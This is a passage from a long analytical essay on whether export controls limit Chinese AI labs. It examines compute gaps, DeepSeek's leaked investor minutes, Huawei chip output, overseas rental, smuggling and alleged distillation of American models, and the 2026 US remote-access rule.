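Cheaper models could even increase the total demand for chips. The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making coal power worth using for more purposes. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies this argument, now called the Jevons paradox, to DeepSeek's cheap models of January 2025, which it says caused an "explosion of demand". *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that there is no natural limit to how much compute reasoning models can use, as long as longer reasoning keeps improving the results.

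The paradox depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. Suppose better software halves both the compute needed for each answer and its price. With an elasticity of 1.2, buyers ask for 2.3 times as many answers, and total compute rises by about 15%. With an elasticity of 0.5, they ask for 1.4 times as many, and total compute falls by about 29%.

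*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites both elasticities from studies of cloud computing. The higher one describes demand for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, and the lower one comes from more recent research. Neither measures demand for AI. Use of AI was also rising quickly before DeepSeek cut its prices, so the growth since then does not by itself show how much the lower prices increased use.

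If demand for computing responds strongly to better efficiency, a chip shortage costs Chinese companies more, because they have more profitable uses for each chip they cannot get. If demand responds weakly, efficiency eases the shortage. In both cases, the Jevons paradox describes how many chips companies want, and a lab can want more chips without needing them to build a good model.

### What if extra compute stops mattering?

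The best theoretical case for the Chinese argument accepts that the compute ratio may never close, and questions how much the ratio matters. Language models improve with more training compute, but each doubling helps less than the one before. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that these diminishing returns will let models with small budgets approach the performance of the best. They use this relationship between training compute, C, and loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

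loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of training can remove. The formula gives labs A and B losses of about 1.80 and 1.86, a difference of 0.059. After both become four times as efficient, the difference is 0.048. Lab A still has 20 times as much effective compute as lab B, but its lead in predicting text has shrunk by about a fifth.

The paper's main example is more extreme, comparing a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. With the exponent above, the difference in loss grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the spending gap keeps growing. With an older estimate of the exponent, the difference peaks after about ten years. The paper concludes that restricting compute may not be enough to keep frontier capabilities from spreading.

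Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost users a similar amount to run, scores had moved closer to the best overall. Among models with a similar number of parameters, the gap looked constant or was growing. They also doubt that their theory applies to models that learn from trial and error or from AI-generated data, as reasoning models now do. Two models can also predict text almost equally well but differ greatly in ability, for example if only one has learned arithmetic.

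In 2026 Gundlach and Thompson helped revise the argument. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether better efficiency cancels a compute advantage depends on how performance is measured. If a score has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, a developer with less compute eventually gets close to it and the gap disappears. If performance can keep rising without limit, the gap may last or grow.

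One example is the length of task that a model can finish without help. If every step of a long task must succeed, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task the model can handle. Under the formula above, and treating the part of the loss that training can remove as a measure of errors, lab A's model could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as lab B's could. If B's model could manage ten hours of work, A's could manage 16. Once progress had raised B's to 100 hours, A's would be at about 160, so the gap would have grown from six hours to about 60.

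This example also shows how much compute such a lead can take, since lab A uses 20 times as much to handle tasks 1.6 times as long. Many customers would not pay for the difference. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios for *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Pilz and colleagues give the older example of software that reads handwritten digits. It passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvement hardly matters.

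A small lead can still be valuable when rivals compete directly. A trading firm may profit from being slightly faster than its competitors, and a cyberattack may succeed because the attacker's model finds a weakness just before the defender's does. In such cases, a lab that is always a few months behind may keep losing.

Some capabilities become useful or dangerous once a model passes a fixed level. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that chip controls delay a rival in reaching that level but do not stop it permanently. This gives some support to the Chinese claim that controls will fail in the long run. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly warns that efficiency gains could eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

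How soon that happens depends heavily on the rate of progress, which is disputed. Cutting the compute required for a given capability 10,000-fold would take more than eight years at threefold a year, but four at tenfold. Both figures assume that progress continues at the same pace, including for labs that can't get the chips to test their ideas at scale.

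## How large is the compute gap, and what do Chinese developers say about it?

Liang Wenfeng said the chip embargo was DeepSeek's main problem five months before V3 made the company famous. Outside estimates also point to a large shortage. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and one of China's largest data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. It is harder to say how much of the lag in Chinese models comes from this shortage.

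### Liang Wenfeng's two diagnoses

In the July 2024 interview with Yu, Liang said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise funds soon. He said money had never been the problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". High-Flyer was paying for everything at the time, so he had no investors to persuade.

Liang also saw problems other than chips. He thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, rather than the one or two years people often cite. He said Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people. His estimate that Chinese labs needed four times the compute for the same result also reflected their methods and data.

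Two years later he apparently gave a simpler diagnosis. As Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reports, Liang met potential investors behind closed doors in May 2026 for almost four hours, and a transcript spread on Chinese social media in July. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, saw minutes of the meeting. Zhang Yushuo, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, quotes Liang as tracing "all the differences we see in talent, model capabilities, and applications" to computing power. According to the minutes:

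- DeepSeek had computing resources equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, the family that includes the H100 and H800, and most of them had arrived in the previous two months.
- DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, while using about one-twentieth of their compute to get comparable results.
- It aimed to cut the lag to between three and six months, despite the limits on buying chips.
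- The largest models in the world had about 800 billion active parameters, against tens of billions for the best Chinese ones.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Yicai reported them on 23 July. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported two days later that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript either. But its sources said that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. This suggests that the leak was broadly genuine, but it does not confirm any particular number. Accounts of the lag also differ. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Levi Li, 2026) gives six to 18 months for China's AI industry as a whole.

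Liang had reasons to stress chips. He was raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), and Fan and Li report that DeepSeek wanted further money partly to expand its computing capacity. A chip shortage would help justify that request, and it is a more flattering explanation for trailing a rival than a lack of ability. But Liang had already called the chip bans the problem in 2024, when he was not looking for investors, and he put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the 2026 round.

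Other parts of the transcript conflict with the claim that compute explains the whole gap. In one of the answers translated by The Low Down, a newsletter from Momentum Works, Liang says that DeepSeek trails American labs mainly in high-quality data annotation, the work of writing and checking examples for a model to learn from. American labs started earlier, while Chinese labs had been doing it seriously for only about half a year. Liang says that neither money nor chips limit how fast this work can expand, and he expects Chinese labs to largely solve the problem within a year. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it.

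He also says that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips, which fits Barnett's finding that researchers could have developed many important techniques on eight H100s or fewer. He complains that far too many Chinese companies are building their own large models, compared with only about three American companies, and that this spreads resources thin. Export controls did not cause that duplication.

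Liang partly agrees with the Chinese argument about efficiency. He thinks Chinese labs may have a lasting cost advantage because American labs have never had to take cost as seriously. But he also sees "no ceiling to the scaling of language models". If he is right, a lab with more chips can keep using them to train better models, and good algorithms will not make its advantage worthless.

### Do the figures in the minutes make sense?

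A lag of 12 to 18 months fits the 15 months calculated in the previous section for a lab with one-twentieth of the leader's compute, assuming compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve 2.8-fold each year. The leaked figures are therefore consistent with each other, though this doesn't prove they are accurate.

The same assumptions show how hard it would be to cut the lag to three to six months. Turning the formula round gives the largest gap in compute that DeepSeek could have:

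compute ratio = (4 × 2.8)^(lag in years)

The ratio is about 3.3 for a lag of six months and about 1.8 for a lag of three months. DeepSeek would therefore need between 30% and 55% of the leaders' compute. If it stayed at one-twentieth of their compute, its algorithms would have to be 6 to 11 times as efficient as theirs. Distillation and copying could make up some of the difference.

Another claim in the minutes is harder to accept as it stands. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. Suppose it trained such a model on 33 trillion tokens, as it did V4-Pro:

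6 × 800 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

At the speed DeepSeek measured when training V3 on H800s, this run would take about 114 million chip hours. At $2 per chip hour, it would cost about $230 million, or 3% of the money DeepSeek had just raised.

Liang may have been counting all the other costs of such a model, including experiments, failed runs, reinforcement learning, chips bought at Chinese prices and serving users. DeepSeek would also run short of time before money, because the training run would occupy 20,000 H800s for about eight months, leaving none for research or customers. The 800 billion figure is Liang's own estimate, since the leading American labs do not publish the size of their models.

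### Other Chinese voices

Before state media took up the idea that DeepSeek had made compute unimportant, some people in the Chinese industry had already rejected it. On 26 January 2025, the day before Nvidia's shares fell, the investor Guangmi Li brought together dozens of AI researchers, investors and developers to discuss R1 in private. The organisers published a summary without attributing individual remarks. In ChinaTalk's translation, the summary concludes that demand for compute is still strong and "no company has enough". Geopolitechs' translation, *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, is slightly milder and says most companies are struggling to meet their needs.

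The participants distinguished between explorers and followers. An explorer has to train many models to find out what works, while a follower can use a method that someone else has proved. They estimated that followers need about a tenth as much compute as explorers. They thought that a group with 10,000 chips would not always get better results than one with 1,000, but that a group with only 100 would wait too long for each experiment to finish.

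This explains how a lab with few chips can stay close behind the leaders, and why it would struggle to overtake them. Once it reaches the frontier, it has nobody left to follow and must use its own resources to explore. The participants thought DeepSeek might do better still with 100,000 or 200,000 chips. They estimated that it actually had about 10,000 old A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, and dismissed an American executive's claim that it had 50,000 chips.

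A year later, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described a similar mood and contrasted it with the popular belief that China was about to catch up.

Huawei's leaders have been much more optimistic. In November 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told contestants in an international programming competition that he expected an oversupply of computing power, according to Caixin Global. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported another Huawei manager's claim that domestic chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei sells the main substitute for Nvidia's chips and benefits if customers believe its chips are good enough and easy to get. Liang has the opposite incentive, so production figures are a better guide than either side's statements.

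### How much compute does China have?

Analysts usually convert different chips into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total processing performance. This lets them add Nvidia's and Huawei's chips together, but it ignores differences in memory, networking and software.

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and other evidence that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that its computers draw 170 megawatts. Epoch AI put the site's computing power at about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would therefore have the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

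The record for data centre capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A Google site held the record then with about 80,000 H100 equivalents, which is roughly what Horinger has now, 27 months later. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 by early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at the same rate, Horinger will then have about 3% of the largest site's capacity, down from 7% now.

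China's share of all AI compute is larger than this comparison suggests. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about 15% of the world's GPU cluster performance was in China and about three-quarters in the United States. This count by location leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data on who owns the chips and puts China's share at around 11%, measured by electrical power. Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's, so China's share of computing performance is probably lower. The forecast assumes that China's share will rise to about 15% by 2031.

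| Comparison | Date | China as a share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU clusters in China, share of world performance (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | 15% |
| Chips owned by China, share of world total by power (Europe 2031) | Latest estimate | about 11% |
| Horinger compared with the world's largest AI data centre (Epoch AI) | November 2026 | about 7% |
| DeepSeek compared with leading American labs (leaked minutes) | May 2026 | about 5% |
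| Huawei's yearly output compared with Nvidia's (Epoch AI) | 2026 | less than 4% |

The first two rows count chips already in place, including many that Nvidia sold to China while those sales were legal. The last row compares what the two companies add in a year. Because Huawei adds so little, China's share of the world's compute will tend to fall unless it imports more chips or other Chinese chipmakers expand quickly.

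The table also suggests that the national gap explains only part of DeepSeek's disadvantage. On the 2025 figures, the United States had about five times as much compute as China, but DeepSeek reportedly had only a twentieth as much as its American rivals. The remaining factor of four reflects how each country divides its compute among companies. DeepSeek is much smaller than ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent, and many Chinese labs compete for the same limited supply. Epoch AI points out that US companies other than the leading labs also hold a lot of AI compute, although OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing theirs faster than the world total is growing. The factor of four is rough because the two estimates are a year apart and measure different things.

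### How far behind are the models?

Epoch AI's average lag of seven months comes from comparing models' benchmark results. Participants in the January 2025 session said that DeepSeek had shown the lag to be three to nine months, when outsiders had assumed two years. The most pessimistic of these estimates, the 12 to 18 months in the leaked minutes, came from the head of one of China's best labs.

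Liang may have been thinking of abilities that public tests measure poorly. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which makes the lag look shorter. But he was describing DeepSeek, while Epoch AI tracks whichever Chinese model is best at the time. If the compute gap is fivefold instead of 20-fold, the formula above gives a lag of eight months, close to Epoch AI's average. This may be a coincidence, because no single Chinese lab can use all the country's chips.

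Differences in test scores make the gap look even smaller. *US vs China*, an online dashboard citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, puts the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percentage points apart, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. Fogelson and colleagues' point about scores with a maximum applies here, because the difference can shrink even if Chinese models stay seven months behind.

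China's lag has stayed short, so anyone who expected the controls to keep it out of advanced AI was wrong. But the current lag doesn't show how short it would have been if Chinese developers had had more chips.

### Why can't Huawei fill the gap?

In a 2026 study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, almost twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Even at the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's output by this measure.

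The gap is still smaller than some supporters of the controls have claimed. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published an argument that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased its own a hundredfold by 2027. On Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase on this year's output would give Huawei almost four times what Nvidia makes now.

Memory is the tightest limit. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips, and China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce it in quantity. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, calculated that Chinese buyers had built up about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between Washington's announcement of new restrictions in December 2024 and when those restrictions took full effect.

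Patel and colleagues expected this stockpile to run out and Huawei's output to fall in 2026. They thought CXMT could supply enough high-bandwidth memory for at most 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They estimated that China's chip factories could have supported more than 5 million if memory were unlimited. That difference is some of the best evidence that the controls limit China's chip production, although it is a forecast by analysts who favour the controls.

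The forecast underestimated how many chips Huawei would produce. According to Epoch AI, half of this year's chips are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which appears to use slower memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but Huawei designed it for the part of inference where bandwidth matters least. This is a good example of the adaptation that Chinese commentators describe. It let Huawei produce more chips, but they are suitable for fewer tasks.

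Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 510,000 depend on HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's.

Chip factories are the other limit. The American controls and those of allied countries keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei can compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, the share of usable pieces is roughly:

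usable share = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

If a factory left 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of pieces the size of the 910C's (6.65 cm²) would be free of defects, compared with about 45% of pieces the size of the 950's (4 cm²). The defect rate is invented, but the example shows why Huawei probably made the 950's pieces smaller even though this limited the chip's power.

Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch up this decade. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. That would still be up to 20 times its present output, and possibly enough for many practical uses.

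### Running models on Ascend

Chinese labs have made much more progress in running models on Huawei's chips than in training them. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek still generated most of its output on Western hardware. By December 2026, DeepSeek was serving V4.1-Flash to large numbers of users on the Ascend 950. On 1 December it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to do this, which also runs on Nvidia's chips. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, quotes an analyst who says that small Chinese companies can now run models on domestic chips without starting from scratch.

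Inference suits Huawei's hardware partly because generating an answer depends more on memory speed than on calculation. In the first stage of inference, the chip reads the whole input at once, which takes a lot of calculation. In the second, it generates the answer one token at a time, repeatedly fetching the model's weights from memory. Huawei makes the 950PR for the first stage and the 950DT, which has faster memory, for the second. The 950DT does only about half as many 8-bit calculations a second as an H100, a chip from 2022, but its memory is about as fast.

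Huawei also connects far more chips into one system, up to 8,192 in its new SuperPoD, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. A mixture-of-experts model can spread its experts over many chips, so each chip stores and calculates less. But data may have to pass through several crowded links to reach a distant chip, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows the system.

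In the leaked minutes, according to Zhang Yushuo, Liang was enthusiastic about the hardware and considered the SuperPoD comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in both performance and price. Epoch AI's figures partly support this. The 950DT and Nvidia's B300 may offer about the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 offers more than three times as much computing power per dollar. Liang said production capacity was now the main constraint, ahead of the technology and its software.

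Huawei had apparently set aside 16,000 Ascend 950s for DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. On paper, those chips have about as much computing power as 8,000 H100s. Liang reportedly said that his competitors needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips", and that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a domestic industry.

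DeepSeek's own figures show what a shortage of such chips costs. Chu reports that each Ascend 950DT brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. Epoch AI assumes the chip costs about $20,000. At that price, a chip in constant use would pay for itself in about 47 days, not counting electricity, staff or the rest of the machine. A company with customers waiting therefore has every reason to buy more chips, however efficient its models are.

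### Training models on Ascend

Training is harder because tens of thousands of chips may have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and software faults can slow or stop the whole run. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI recounts that when DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

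DeepSeek is still trying to train on more domestic chips. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang had told investors this was a major priority, and that he expected Huawei to start delivering chips for it as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. The investors seem to have had doubts, since ChinaTalk notes that training on domestic chips drew more questions at the May meeting than any other subject.

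Meituan, a Chinese company best known for delivering food, says it has already trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of this claim as an open question. If true, the claim would show that Chinese chips can support a large training run, but not how much longer the run took or how much more it cost than it would have on Nvidia's hardware.

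Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it, and expects them to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. It expects them to train on domestic chips when they have to and accept the extra cost. Their work could gradually reduce that cost, because each lab that pushes Ascend chips to their limits finds faults that Huawei can then fix, much as Nvidia improved CUDA by working with the leading American labs. Chinese labs also publish more about their models, which helps Huawei design chips to suit them.

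## How far do Chinese labs depend on American chips and models?

Chinese labs still depend heavily on American chips, especially for training, and some have probably saved compute by learning from American models. Data centres abroad supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to an estimate by Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, cited by Kok and colleagues. Chinese firms have also bought American chips under licence and, allegedly, from smugglers. The strong Chinese models of 2025 and 2026 therefore don't show how well their developers would have done without American chips.

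If a lab succeeds using chips that the controls were meant to keep from it, its success shows that the controls leak. Leaks can make controls futile in practice, but they don't show that good algorithms make the chips unnecessary. Closing the leaks will hardly slow Chinese labs if they need few American chips, but it will slow them if they did well because they kept getting those chips. In November 2026 Washington moved to close the largest legal route to the chips, so these two explanations are now being tested.

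### Renting, buying and smuggling

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet did not fall under the export rules. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

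BIS now seems to take a stricter view of some past arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's new statements about the legal status of those arrangements "significant but contestable". If BIS is wrong, most of these companies were legally using a gap in the rules.

Renting abroad mattered most for training. *小微日活3000万* ("Xiaowei has 30 million daily users"; 卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Tencent's results, reports that Chinese companies commonly train models overseas and run them in China. This suits the available hardware, because Huawei's chips are much better at inference than at training. It also means the 30% figure probably understates how much Chinese developers relied on foreign data centres to build new models.

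Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese firms would be able to use the equivalent of about one million H100s abroad at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The increase of 1.8 million is about twice the computing power of all the chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026.

Chinese companies were also willing to pay a lot for compute. Tencent had 58.2 billion yuan more cash than debt at the end of June 2026, but 13.7 billion yuan more debt than cash three months later. 卫夕指北 attributes most of this change to advance payments for compute. Tencent's free cash flow for the quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, or plus 16.9 billion without those payments, so it must have paid about 86 billion yuan (roughly $13 billion) in advance. Some of this compute may be for running models, and some may be in China. But Tencent is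 leaving some of its prepaid contracts because of the new American rule, which suggests those contracts were for chips overseas.

Chinese firms have also bought many American chips legally. The H800s used to train V3 were legal when Nvidia sold them. According to Wang, Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Licensed sales of the H200 could have added many more in 2026, but Nvidia stopped shipping the chip and Beijing reportedly held back about 600,000 of them.

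An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100 but more and faster memory. The chips that Beijing held back therefore had about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for 2026. A government that badly needed compute in the short term would probably not refuse them unless it cared more about protecting the market for Chinese chips.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The case proves some smuggling took place, but at about $30,000 a chip, that is only about 5,000 chips.

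The same month, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. According to the report, smugglers had installed the chips in data centres in other countries, then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres and that the scheme seemed far-fetched, but that it followed up every tip.

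If genuine, Liang's reported remark to investors about "noncompliant chips" suggests that DeepSeek had a source of chips outside the rules. The remark doesn't identify the source or the number of chips it provided.

### How distillation saves compute

A lab without American chips can also benefit from them by training its model on the outputs of a stronger model developed with them. Teaching a model to solve difficult mathematics problems through reinforcement learning uses compute on many failed attempts. If a stronger model can already solve the problems, the lab can collect its solutions and train its own model to imitate them, without repeating the trial and error that the stronger model's developer has already done.

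DeepSeek measured how much a model gains from training on a stronger model's output in the first version of its R1 paper. It gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the resulting model solved 47.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained the same base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of R1. This version solved 72.6% without any reinforcement learning of its own.

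DeepSeek was distilling its own model, which is normal practice. It concluded that distillation was economical, but that going beyond the current limits of AI might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation helps a lab approach the performance of an existing model, but someone still has to use the compute to build that model.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. It acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate and widely used method, and that leading labs use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objected that these three labs had broken its terms of service and its ban on use from China. Anthropic has since put the number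 of exchanges at nearly 200 million.

These numbers are small compared with a main training run. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges would contain 400 billion tokens, less than 3% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. But they are very large compared with the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Distillation on this scale could replace much of the later training that teaches a model to reason, write code and use tools, but not the initial training on trillions of tokens of text.

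OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and took its complaint to American lawmakers in February 2026. In material published with the R1 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them deliberately.

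In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet found. Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, replied that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Moonshot has denied the accusations against it. China's commerce ministry said that similar charges by American officials had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) ("Anthropic says Chinese models leaked Chinese users' data to its models for 'distillation' training").

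Tian's reply defends the method but doesn't address whether the companies used false accounts. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. Even if its counts are right, they measure how much data the labs collected, not how much their models improved. The several-fold saving that Epoch AI thought possible would close only part of a 20-fold gap in compute.

If the accusations are true, they weaken the case for relying on chip controls alone, because a lab can get some of the benefit of American compute through an ordinary user account. They also weaken the claim that Chinese labs made up for missing chips with better algorithms, because part of the apparent efficiency would come from compute that American companies had used.

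### The remote-access rule as a test

The remote-access rule that BIS announced on 16 November 2026 requires a licence for data centres that give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. Data centres that share resources as a single system count together, so operators cannot easily avoid the rule by splitting the work across sites. Supplying one million H100s within the limit would take more than 1,300 separate data centres. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned recipients.

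Better algorithms weaken the rule somewhat. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would be almost three times the limit, but a lab could train the same model on 750 of these chips in about five months instead of less than two, without anyone needing a licence. V4-Pro, which took about three times as much compute, would need more than a year, and by then the leading labs would have better models.

The loss of rented chips should slow Chinese labs, but not by years. At the growth rates used earlier, fourfold a year for compute and 2.8-fold for algorithms (11.2-fold together), a follower that suddenly lost 30% of its compute would have an extra lag of:

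ln(1 ÷ 0.7) ÷ ln(11.2) ≈ 0.15 years, or a little under two months

A company that trained mostly abroad could lose much more. If it lost two-thirds of its training chips, the same calculation gives a lag of about five and a half months. The lag would also grow over time if the rule slowed the growth of Chinese compute. If that compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the lag would increase by more than three months every year. These effects would not show up clearly in comparisons of finished models after only a few weeks.

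The first evidence came from Tencent's earnings call on 18 November, when its president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. Tencent had been releasing a major version or preview about every two months, and 卫夕指北 wrote that the market had expected the next generation around the end of the year.

Tencent did not expect its cloud business to suffer, because it mainly runs finished models. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said it could do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips (Ganglani 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). He also said that the number of tokens Tencent could generate with a fixed number of chips had risen dramatically in recent months. Efficiency gains have thus offset much of the effect of compute controls on inference,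 as the Chinese argument predicts, but training still suffers when the best chips become harder to get.

Alibaba gave a more mixed account the next day. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect the following year's products and services, and that cloud revenue growth could slow to between 30% and 45% before recovering to at least 50% by 2028. Kok and colleagues report that Alibaba could also scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres. But Wu kept Alibaba's 2030 revenue targets and said it was too early to know how the rule would affect its Qwen models.

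Both companies had reasons to present the rule as they did. The rule gives Tencent an acceptable explanation for a late model, whatever the actual cause. Alibaba plans to list its chip division, T-Head, in Hong Kong, so it benefits if investors believe that T-Head can replace Nvidia. Still, executives usually prefer to reassure investors, so their admissions of likely delay are more credible than their confidence about the longer term.

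The evidence from smaller companies is weaker:

- **Z.ai:** The start-up's GLM-5.5 model ran late. Training a large model takes months, so the delay may have begun before the rule.
- **Moonshot:** The company may take twelve months or more between major releases instead of six. This is an expectation about future models, and it could change if Moonshot finds other chips.
- **DeepSeek:** Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes reports in November that DeepSeek had limited non-paying users to save computing power. It cut off long conversations, and users noticed daily caps and a maximum length for their messages. This shows a shortage of chips for inference, but not that the rule caused it.

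Suppliers and lenders reacted quickly. According to Kok and colleagues, bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank Investment Banking Group, said at least two companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips had suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia. He expected new model releases to slow significantly and the effects to worsen in the following months.

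The rule's full effects will take longer to appear. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS may grant some applications or change the rule after public comment. Some Chinese companies may also have prepared for the rule. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reported four days before the announcement that companies were trying to reserve chips abroad because they feared new restrictions. Its three anonymous sources did not say how much capacity anyone had secured.

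American models became harder to access at almost the same time. On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested that the company's new defences had reduced the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the cause may be a shortage of American chips, of training data from American models, or of both.

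Comparing companies could help separate these causes. Ho thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba will cope best because they invested early in data centres and hardware in China, while Moonshot and MiniMax are the most vulnerable because they would have to rent from their rivals. If the start-ups fall behind and the large companies do not, that would suggest access to chips matters. But Anthropic has also accused Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, so they may have lost access to both chips and American models. The best evidence would come from a start-up that had rented many chips abroad but made little use of American models.

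### Will tighter controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

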